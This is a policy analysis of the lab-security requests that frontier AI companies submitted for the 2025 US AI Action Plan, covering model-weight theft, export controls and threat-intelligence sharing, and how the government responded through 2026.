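# What frontier AI developers asked of the US government on lab security in 2025, and what they got

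## The 2025 request for comments and what the companies sent

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. Thousands responded, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Most of their requests concerned electricity, chips, copyright and state laws. Between them, they also asked for help protecting their labs from spies and thieves: intelligence about attackers, faster security clearances, security standards for AI data centers, and government action against espionage by foreign governments. The White House published its AI Action Plan that July.

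### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them using enormous amounts of text and other data. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, describes what a thief gains by stealing a model's weights. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A rival who wanted to reproduce either one would also need the data and the unpublished training methods. Someone who steals the weights needs only the money to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of its architecture, the design the developer fixes before training. The thief may be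 able to infer the architecture from the weights. A stolen copy also runs outside the developer's control, so nobody can restrict its use or watch for abuse. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Lab security covers a developer's research secrets, computers and staff as well as its model weights, and it has to deal with sabotage and disloyal insiders as well as theft from outside. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than the rest. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which gives defenders a chance to notice or block the copying. Most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can give them an interface that resists copying. An engineer, by contrast,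 can memorize an architecture and leave the building with it. Guarding the weights of open-weight models achieves nothing, because their developers publish them for anyone to download.

RAND graded defenses on five security levels, according to the attacker they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals who make a moderate effort against easy targets. Level 3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 the standard operations of the leading state hacking services. Level 5, usually written SL5, should stop those services even when they have made the developer a top priority. The companies' current levels are mostly guesswork. The speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, put most frontier developers somewhere between finishing level 2 and settling into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, and added that nobody states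 this publicly.

The companies knew this work well, since 14 of the 32 experts RAND interviewed were senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND covered only what developers could do on their own, not the role of governments. The companies addressed that role in their March 2025 filings, but none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used RAND's levels or told the government which level it hoped to reach.

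### The request and who answered it

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025 and which gave officials 180 days to write it. Two weeks later, on 6 February, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which is part of the White House, put out a Request for Information (RFI), a formal call for public comment. The Federal Register published it as *Request for Information* (2025) under the name of NITRD, the coordinating office for federal computing research at the National Science Foundation. OSTP asked open-ended questions, and the law firm Mintz (2025) noted that its suggested topics included data centers, chips, open-source development and procurement. Comments closed on 15 March.

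An agency that proposes a binding regulation must address the significant objections it receives, but it doesn't have to respond to comments on an RFI. OpenAI and Google also included a notice in their filings that allowed the government to reuse the contents in the plan without attribution. So a clause in the plan that resembles a company's request did not necessarily come from that company.

Mintz reported a first count of 8,755 comments. The government published them on 24 April, and NITRD's page of *Comments Received in Response to* the request holds 10,068, even after the office removed duplicates and off-topic submissions. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the whole collection and corrected a few of its mistakes by hand. They counted 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture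 capital firms, and 9,318 from a broad "civil society" group of private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside technology. They discarded the other 485 as unserious or too vague.

Six of those 16 large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that works on managing the most severe risks of frontier models. The Forum also sent a response, *FMF Response* (2025), so there are seven documents from or on behalf of the leading developers.

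### Seven filings compared

Anthropic (2025) filed first, nine days before the deadline. OpenAI's filing, under the name of its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), and Google's *Response* (2025) are both dated 13 March. The entries below for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon come from Carvão and colleagues, who quote those filings by page number. The lengths given for these three are minimums inferred from the page numbers.

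| Sender | Date (2025) | Length | Where the protection of laboratories comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 10 pages | A section of its own (pp. 5–6) with eight recommendations |
| OpenAI, signed by Lehane | 13 March | 15 pages | No section; requests inside the proposals on state laws, exports and government adoption |
| Google | 13 March | 12 pages | A few sentences (pp. 9–10) under government adoption and technical standards |
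| Frontier Model Forum | 14 March | Three short sections | No direct request; testing, standards and coordination among agencies |
| Microsoft | By 15 March | At least 14 pages | Foreign threats and classified cloud services, in the account of Carvão and colleagues |
| Meta | By 15 March | At least 12 pages | Chiefly the case for open models, in the same account |
| Amazon | By 15 March | At least 5 pages | Secure cloud services for government, in the same account |

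Anthropic divided its filing between national security and American prosperity. Under national security it gave equal weight to government testing of powerful models, export controls, and the security of what it called frontier labs. Its eight recommendations on lab security range from threat intelligence and clearances to standards for computing clusters and a study of what highly autonomous models may require. Anthropic raised the risk of theft again in the section on energy, warning that developers who moved abroad for cheap power and stored their model weights there could expose those weights to foreign governments.

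OpenAI organized its proposals around five subjects: preemption (federal law overriding state law), export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. Lab security comes up in four of them, always as part of another proposal. OpenAI included classified threat intelligence in a voluntary partnership with the government that would also shield participating companies from state laws. It proposed controls on staff, weights and computers as conditions for data centers in friendly countries, and common standards for safeguarding data centers as part of a pact with allies. At the end, it requested company clearances alongside an offer to build custom models for national security agencies. OpenAI asked for several of the same things as Anthropic, but its filing has no self-contained passage on lab security that an official could send to the responsible agency.

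Google's filing gave lab security even less attention. In a passage about critical infrastructure, Google supported sharing more threat information with industry and joint research on data center and chip security. It also wanted the Commerce Department to help develop security protocols for frontier models. Google left lab security out of its public summary of the comments.

The Frontier Model Forum has a workstream on securing models and might have been the natural body to speak for all six companies on the subject, but its response made no direct request about lab security. The closest was a request that national security agencies coordinate and share information about the risks of advanced AI. The response did not mention security clearances or intelligence about attackers. The Forum mainly asked for investment in the science of measuring AI systems, American leadership in international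 standards, and cooperation with foreign testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. It also wanted voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release, including test facilities at places like Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory. A joint response tends to contain what every member can sign, so this one is probably a fair measure of how much the companies agreed on. Anthropic had asked for considerably more.

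Microsoft and Amazon wrote about security partly as suppliers. Carvão and colleagues quote Microsoft on threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia and on its investment in classified cloud infrastructure. They quote Amazon on the need for sustained spending on government-specific and classified computing. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) describes a summary of Microsoft's filing that also listed cybersecurity for AI applications as a priority. Meta, which gives its weights away and so has little reason to ask for help guarding them, used most of its submission to argue against restrictions on open models, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

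These three companies may have asked for more than such accounts report, because the press mostly passed over lab security even where a company had given it a section of its own. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the filings two days after the deadline and reported Anthropic's views on chips, energy, procurement and model testing, but none of its eight recommendations on lab security. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* left them out too. Companies that sell security also asked the government to promote it. PYMNTS reported that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, asked for strong protection of AI systems and their training data, and Carvão and colleagues found that Intel, which makes chips, asked for hardware-based protections.

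### The plan and its legal force

The White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025, a day after the 180-day deadline. The plan is 28 pages long (Andrews, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*), and its three pillars cover speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists 30 headings under the pillars, half of them under innovation. The law firm Latham & Watkins counted more than 90 recommendations.

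Each heading is followed by a short argument and a list of "Recommended Policy Actions" for federal agencies. For example, the section on open models in AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency to bring stakeholders together to promote such models among smaller businesses, but sets no date or budget. Some actions have a lead agency and partners, while others have no agency assigned.

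The AI Action Plan has no pillar on lab security, and the relevant actions are scattered. The closest heading is "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", the fourteenth of fifteen in the innovation pillar. Other relevant actions appear under the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and one on intelligence about foreign AI projects is under "Enable AI Adoption".

Nothing in the plan is law. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025) described its contents as nonbinding policy goals, and Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that the initiatives cannot move forward until the agencies act. An agency may be able to carry out a recommendation with the powers and funds it already has, but otherwise it needs Congress. The president could not have granted some of the companies' requests on his own. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, for example, that overriding state AI laws takes an act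 of Congress.

Trump signed three executive orders, which bind agencies, on the day the plan was released. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists them as orders against "woke" AI in government, on faster permits for data centers, and on exports of American AI technology. The first turned one of the plan's recommendations, that agencies buy only models free of ideological bias, into an immediate instruction. None of the three dealt with lab security, so the companies' requests on that subject were backed only by the plan, which has less force than an order.

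Adoption in the plan and delivery by an agency are therefore separate outcomes, and the section on each request covers both up to December 2026. For a hearing in January 2026, half a year after the plan's release, the House Science Committee (2026) was still preparing questions about how OSTP was coordinating the agencies' work on the plan, what was hindering its recommendations, and what legislation might help.

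## The argument from competition with China

The companies' main argument for their requests was competition with China. President Trump's January 2025 order had already made American dominance in AI the purpose of the plan, so companies had reason to present whatever they wanted as a way of staying ahead. Anthropic argued most fully that this competition was a reason to protect labs, while OpenAI and Meta mostly used it to support other requests.

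### How one theft could weaken the chip controls

Anthropic's case depends on export controls, which require companies to get a Commerce Department license before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and much of the machinery for making them, out of China. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, so a country that cannot buy them should fall behind.

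Anthropic set out the argument in one paragraph of its filing. It runs as follows:

1. Individual AI systems are already worth billions of dollars, which attracts sophisticated thieves.
2. They are also the product of computing power that the United States has deliberately denied to certain countries. Anthropic wrote that this doubles their appeal as targets.
3. The theft of even one frontier model could therefore "significantly harm" the whole system of export controls, because the thief would at once hold what the restricted chips had produced.
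4. So the federal government should work with the industry to improve security at the labs.

Anthropic told the White House that AI systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

Billions of dollars is a high figure for one model. It is many times what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and a thief who copies a model doesn't acquire the developer's customers. Models also lose value fast. Lehane told the White House that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. On those figures, a model stolen last year has little commercial value today. But a foreign intelligence service doesn't need to sell the model. It would want the best one available now, for hacking or weapons research, and could use it to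 generate training data for its own model. The theft would gain it time, which the United States also hopes to gain from export controls.

The claim that a model embodies denied computing power is right about training, which a thief doesn't have to repeat, but the thief still needs chips to run the model. Anthropic stressed how much this matters. In its filing, it asked the government to stop sales of the H20, which Nvidia introduced in 2024 for the Chinese market and which fell outside the existing controls. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training, but Anthropic wrote that it excels at generating text. Developers now have their models generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error that has driven much recent progress. In its response to the finished plan that July, Anthropic added that the newest reasoning models become more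 capable the more computing power they have while working on a task.

If so, a thief who is short of chips could run a stolen model for a small group of hackers or weapons scientists, but would struggle to serve a whole economy or to train the model much further. Chip controls therefore limit the damage from a theft, which is greatest when the thief's country already has plenty of chips for running models.

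A stolen model also goes out of date. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight months later, so anyone who had stolen the first would soon have been behind again. To keep up, they would have had to steal the next model too, or train one with chips that the export controls made scarce. "Significantly harm" is therefore easier to defend than a claim that one theft would make the controls useless. However, an intruder who gets into a lab's network once may stay there and take each new model as it appears.

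Anthropic gave the least support for its claim that the danger justifies government help. A company with billions at stake already has a reason to protect its models, and the government could order it to do so at its own expense. The best reply is that the company would not bear the whole loss from a theft. A developer will pay to protect its revenue, but it has little reason to pay to protect American export controls. The attackers are also foreign intelligence services, and the government knows things about them that no company can find out alone. Anthropic's requests fit this reply fairly well. Most of the eight are for information, access or technical standards. None is for a subsidy, though one would use federal purchasing to reward companies that invest in security.

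### DeepSeek's progress without a known theft

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. Lehane rated it "at best on par with several US models", which was still remarkable for a company under American chip controls. DeepSeek is not known to have used stolen weights to build it. This suggests an objection to Anthropic's argument: if a Chinese lab can come that close on its own, then the controls are not holding China back, and American labs have little worth stealing.

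R1 is weak evidence that chips don't matter, though, because DeepSeek had American chips. It reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, another chip made for the Chinese market, which the United States did not block until October 2023. This suggests that the controls came late and had gaps, one of which Anthropic was trying to close with its request about the H20. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which securing the weights would not prevent.

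The objection is stronger against Anthropic's claim, in the same filing, that the chip restrictions had "effectively constrained" rival states from making significant advances in AI. That claim is hard to reconcile with R1, or with Lehane's statement a week later that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and Anthropic did not discuss the tension.

R1 also shows that the case for guarding weights weakens as open models catch up, because a thief gains only the difference between the best model in the lab and the best one available for free. In August 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan 2026) described the open models of DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Moonshot as getting uncomfortably close to the American frontier.

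### The government's own chip sales

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, as Anthropic had asked, but reversed the decision in mid-July, about a week before it published the AI Action Plan. The plan nevertheless described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". Anthropic quoted that sentence with approval the day the plan came out and asked the administration to keep the controls on the H20.

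Anthropic argued that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had chips with more raw computing power than the H20 but was struggling to make enough of them. It said no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which limits how fast the chip can run a model. Anthropic also rejected the idea that selling American chips would keep China from building its own chip industry, because it expected the Chinese government to pursue self-reliance either way.

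The administration went further that winter and began to license the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory and so lacks the H20's weakness in training. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to review applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them almost automatically. Licensing records released by a House committee in November 2026 show that BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million for which companies had applied, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each got approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, although the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Anthropic, by comparison, had wanted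 countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign security agreements with the US government before they hosted any data center with more than 50,000 American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over the objections of other agencies, according to reporting by The Information summarized in Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026).

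Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong as of July 2026 (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also limiting imports. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, on condition that most of each company's allowance stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

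These sales undercut Anthropic's original argument, because officials who are loosening the chip controls themselves have little reason to heed a warning that theft would damage those controls. Anthropic could still argue that the sales make lab security more urgent, since a stolen model could do more in China with more chips there. But that argument is about the harm a stolen model could do, and it would hold even if the United States had no export controls.

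### One rival, different requests

OpenAI's filing centered on China. On the first page, Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. From there on, the filing contrasted "democratic AI", built on American principles, with the CCP's authoritarian AI. Lehane used DeepSeek's R1 to gauge the race and compared DeepSeek with Huawei, warning that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models and that building critical infrastructure on them was risky.

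Lehane then listed four strategic advantages that China had. Two were powers of the Chinese state, which can marshal money, energy and talent quickly and can use its foreign infrastructure loans to spread Chinese AI. The other two came from American and European rules that OpenAI wanted changed or kept from spreading. Lehane wrote that AI laws in American states are easier to enforce against domestic companies than Chinese ones, and that copyright limits would deprive American developers of training data that Chinese developers would use anyway. Lehane warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if the Chinese have free access to data and American companies lose the protection of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

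That last claim holds only if copyright is a decisive handicap, and Lehane offered no estimate of its size. Licensing data costs money, as do chips and electricity. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for data. The White House left copyright out of the plan, but Trump made the argument in the speech unveiling it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that he said AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from, and added, "China's not doing it."

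Anthropic used R1 to argue for government testing of AI models. When its staff asked R1 about biological weapons, it answered most of the questions, even when the wording made a malicious purpose plain. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to check quickly whether any new model, foreign or domestic, was dangerous. It conceded that R1 had no capabilities that directly threatened national security, so the test showed that R1 would answer such questions, not that its answers would be much help. The worry was about later models. Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons, and an open model with that knowledge that answered as readily as R1 would be a serious problem.

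Google wrote of a "global AI competition" without naming a competitor, and did not mention DeepSeek. It mentioned China only in a passage about patents, where it reported that the number of US patents granted to Chinese applicants had grown by over 30% in a year. Google argued that foreign holders could use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American developers, so the patent office should preserve its procedure for challenging them. Google may have had commercial reasons for its restraint, since it sells cloud computing around the world and told the White House that existing AI export rules placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

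Meta used the Chinese threat to argue against restricting open models. In a passage that Newton quoted, it wrote that export controls on these models would take the United States out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds.

Newton's broader criticism was that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before the company became well known. (Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic and that he co-hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The evidence supports him on Meta. In March 2024, Meta (2024) argued in comments to another Commerce Department agency that open source would underpin American technological leadership and national security. That November, two months before R1 appeared, Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) argued that American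 open models should win out over Chinese ones. OpenAI's position is similar. Lehane wrote that the proposals came from the company's Economic Blueprint, apart from an updated section on copyright. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint a week before R1's release.

An old request can still have merit, and Meta could fairly reply that DeepSeek had confirmed its warning. But companies cited R1 as evidence for looser copyright rules, more government testing and unrestricted open models, so its release cannot have decided any of these positions. Newton included Anthropic among the companies that cited DeepSeek to support their requests. Anthropic did so for testing, but its passage on lab security does not mention DeepSeek.

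### Export controls on model weights

Anthropic wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights" as well as on chips. Under such a rule, a developer would need a license before it copied a controlled model to a data center abroad. This would give the government a say in where the weights go and how well the company protects them there, but it would not directly stop theft. Requiring a license for open-weight models would come close to banning their publication, because publishing weights makes them available everywhere.

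The United States already had a rule of this kind on paper when the companies wrote. The Biden administration had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, in its last week in office in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy American chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under an arms embargo still could not buy them. The rule also put the first American export controls on model weights. These applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than almost any model had then used, and exempted open-weight models.

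The filings show that the companies saw these controls differently. The table includes IBM (2025), which develops its own open models and filed on 28 February, before the others.

| Company | Chips for China | Diffusion rule | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Add the H20 to the controls | Tighten it: lower the limit of 1,700 H100s (about $40 million) below which orders escape review | Restrict "certain" weights |
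| OpenAI (Lehane) | Keep strict controls; perhaps add chips for running models at scale | Keep the three tiers, move more countries into the top one and drop its caps | Controls, "if any", should also help American models spread |
| Google | "Balanced" controls, better enforcement, faster licensing | Too heavy a burden on American cloud providers | No request |
| IBM | Control hardware, for example by limiting how many processors a country can run together | Clarify the terms for sales through distributors | No controls |

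OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on chips than their language suggests. Anthropic was concerned about chips for running models at scale when it asked for controls on the H20, though OpenAI's Lehane did not name that chip. The companies differed on model weights. Lehane wanted any controls on them to balance protecting American intellectual property against getting the world to use American models instead of Chinese ones.

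IBM argued against any controls on model weights. It cited a July 2024 report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of open weights, and a RAND study that found leading models no more helpful for biological attacks than an internet search. IBM also argued that the more developers build on American open models, the more technological power stays within America's reach. The AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, also asked the administration to avoid export controls on open models.

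The argument about theft complicates this dispute. If a model's weights embody computing power that China cannot buy, a company that publishes them gives that computing power away without anyone having to steal it. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion, and its word "certain" left open which models it meant. Meta and IBM would answer that publication, unlike theft, brings something in return, because foreign developers come to depend on American technology. The value of that dependence is hard to measure, and rivals can benefit from publication too. Newton pointed out that Meta's filing did not mention the researchers who had used its open Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

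The diffusion rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to begin, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, including its controls on closed model weights, and would not enforce it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw the decision and the president's AI deals with Gulf states as a turn from restricting American technology toward promoting it abroad (CNAS 2025).

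In the plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to collect industry proposals for export packages of American chips, models and software, for any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan adopted some measures against chip smuggling, including features that reveal a chip's location and cooperation between the Commerce Department and the Intelligence Community on enforcement. It also recommended new controls on parts for chip-making machines. It proposed nothing to replace the lost controls on model weights. The closest provision in AGORA's copy of the plan is a general statement that the government should work with industry to balance the spread of advanced AI against national security.

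### Open weights after the plan

On open models, Meta and IBM got most of what they wanted. The White House wrote in the plan that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", an argument close to Meta's. The plan let developers decide whether to release their models openly, and promised open models a supportive environment, mainly through better access to computing power for researchers and startups. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

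The companies still feared restrictions a year later. In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organizations, including Meta, IBM, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that others can modify the weights in ways that are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not safe by default either, since thieves can breach them, and that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI, which in 2025 had written only of controls "if any", had moved closer to Meta's position.

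Meta had meanwhile become less open. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the company would keep some of its largest new models proprietary. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that the US needed its own open models that could beat those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting access to the Chinese models. Nolan reported that he also wanted the government to remove obstacles facing American ones, including on training data.

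In October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The license limits commercial use, and Meta gave the model extra safety training because nobody can recall published weights. Meta kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Wang also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered that a good outcome.

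With Muse Wonder, Meta now has a model that a thief would have to steal.

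## Channels for sharing threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, including who they are, how they work and the traces they leave, such as the internet addresses they use. It helps developers defend themselves against planned attacks. American intelligence agencies sometimes learn of an attack before the target does, because they spy on foreign hacking groups, but they keep much of what they find secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all asked the government to share more of this intelligence.

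### What each company asked for

Anthropic made the most specific request and Google the least.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Lehane) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wanted | "classified and unclassified communication channels" | "the tools and classified threat intelligence" to reduce national security risks | "Expanded threat sharing with industry" |
| Threats named | Cyberattacks, and "malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors" | Cyberattacks and weapons that frontier models make more dangerous; "economic espionage by China" | "security threats to AI and threat actor use of AI" |
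| Government partner | The Intelligence Community | The Commerce Department, as a single "front door" to the government | Not stated |
| Direction | Both ways | From government to company | Not stated |
| Template | Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) | A voluntary partnership that also brings relief from state laws | None |

Anthropic wanted AI labs and the US Intelligence Community to share information with each other. The Intelligence Community is made up of 18 agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The agencies would warn labs about hackers, and labs would report what foreign users were trying to do with their models.

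A case that CNAS (March 2026) discussed shows what such a report might contain. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, with people only supervising. Anthropic caught them through its own monitoring. It could read their instructions to Claude, which an agency watching the victims' networks could not. CNAS concluded that sharing between AI companies and the government was essential.

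OpenAI asked that companies joining its proposed partnership receive threat intelligence as one of the benefits. Companies that stayed out would presumably get none. Lehane also wanted strong protections for any information companies gave the government through the partnership, so OpenAI expected to share something in return.

Google's one-sentence request doesn't mention classification, so the government could satisfy it with more unclassified bulletins. Google may have had less need to ask for classified intelligence because it already sold the government cloud services for classified work.

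### How an ISAC works

An ISAC is an organization through which companies in one industry warn each other, and the government, about attacks. American industries began forming them after a 1998 presidential directive on protecting infrastructure. Banks, electric utilities and hospitals each have one. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes them as central hubs for data from the owners and operators of key infrastructure.

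For example, a bank that finds a malicious program on an employee's computer can send the ISAC a digital fingerprint of the file, the address the program was contacting and a description of how it got in. The ISAC's analysts can remove the bank's name, compare the case with others and send the details to the other members, who block the address and search their machines for the file. A color label on each message tells recipients how far they may share it. Members also meet in committees, where they can discuss attacks they would not describe in writing.

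An ISAC can be small. According to Teleinfo Today (2026), eight large telecom companies, including AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, set one up to exchange intelligence in a more private setting. Their chief information security officers sit on its board. Its executive director, Valerie Moon, used to work at the FBI's cyber division and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps organizations defend their computers. An ISAC for frontier labs would have about eight members, too.

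### How secret warnings reach companies

Government agencies can already pass classified information to private companies by briefing employees who hold security clearances. These employees usually have to read the information in a room approved for classified material, and may not repeat it to colleagues who lack a clearance.

An agency can also release part of a report. Intelligence officers call this part the tearline, because it once sat below a line where the reader could tear the page. It usually describes what defenders should look for and omits how the agency learned of the threat.

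If an agency knows which company attackers have chosen, the FBI or CISA can notify that company directly. In a 2013 executive order, President Obama told agencies to write unclassified reports on threats to specific targets and send them to those targets quickly. From such a notice, a company may learn only that a foreign group is interested in it and get a few addresses to search for in its logs.

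Labs can also share information with the government. In January 2025, two months before the filings, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which also explains what the agency does with such reports. Labs therefore already had an unclassified way to report intrusions, but they lacked a regular connection to the intelligence agencies and an agreed way to report misuse unrelated to hacking.

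### The law that protects companies when they share

Companies hesitate to report attacks because a report can lead to lawsuits or attract regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" (technical signs and methods of an attack) with each other and with the government. If they follow its rules, nobody can successfully sue them for sharing, and exchanging indicators with competitors does not break antitrust law. Regulators cannot use a shared indicator against a company's lawful activities, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

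Two of the law's limits matter for Anthropic's request. First, a company that reports to the government generally gets full protection from lawsuits only if it goes through Homeland Security's system. Exceptions include follow-up on an indicator already shared. A lab that answered a warning from the NSA would probably fit that exception, but a lab that contacted the agency first might not. Second, the law covers only cyber threats. The instructions that hackers gave to Claude could count as evidence of an attack method, but a report that someone in another country had asked a model how to make a nerve agent would not count, so a lab that sent one would have to rely on other law.

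The law's future is uncertain. Congress wrote it to last ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods and let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a temporary funding bill in September 2026, runs only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

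A longer renewal has wide support. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that thirty-five business groups asked for ten more years in a letter on 1 November, and that senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have also pressed for an extension without conditions. The House put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill, but the Senate left it out. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will not accept a long-term renewal without a provision on free speech. He says CISA's past work on disinformation threatened free speech.

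The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) calls the legal obstacles to sharing a myth, because the antitrust agencies have said for over two decades that legitimate sharing of security information is lawful. But antitrust was only one of the risks, and the loss of another protection suggests that companies share less when legal protections are removed. For nearly twenty years the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let companies discuss threats with officials in private. Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025, the month of the AI filings. Some industries then cut back their contact with the government, and the oil and gas industry halted some of its sharing, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The replacement council lacks the liability protections that companies had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure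 Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

### The plan's answer

The AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Unlike existing ISACs, which each serve an industry, it would focus on a technology. Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" among the country's critical infrastructure sectors.

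The label matches Anthropic's request, but the purpose is much closer to Google's. An ISAC that serves power companies and hospitals would mostly warn them about attacks that use AI and about flaws in the AI systems they have bought. The frontier labs would be useful members, because they know their models and can see some of the misuse. But the clause does not name them as organizations to protect, gives the Intelligence Community no role, and does not mention classified channels. The plan's separate clause on protecting AI innovations mentions the intelligence agencies but creates no such channel.

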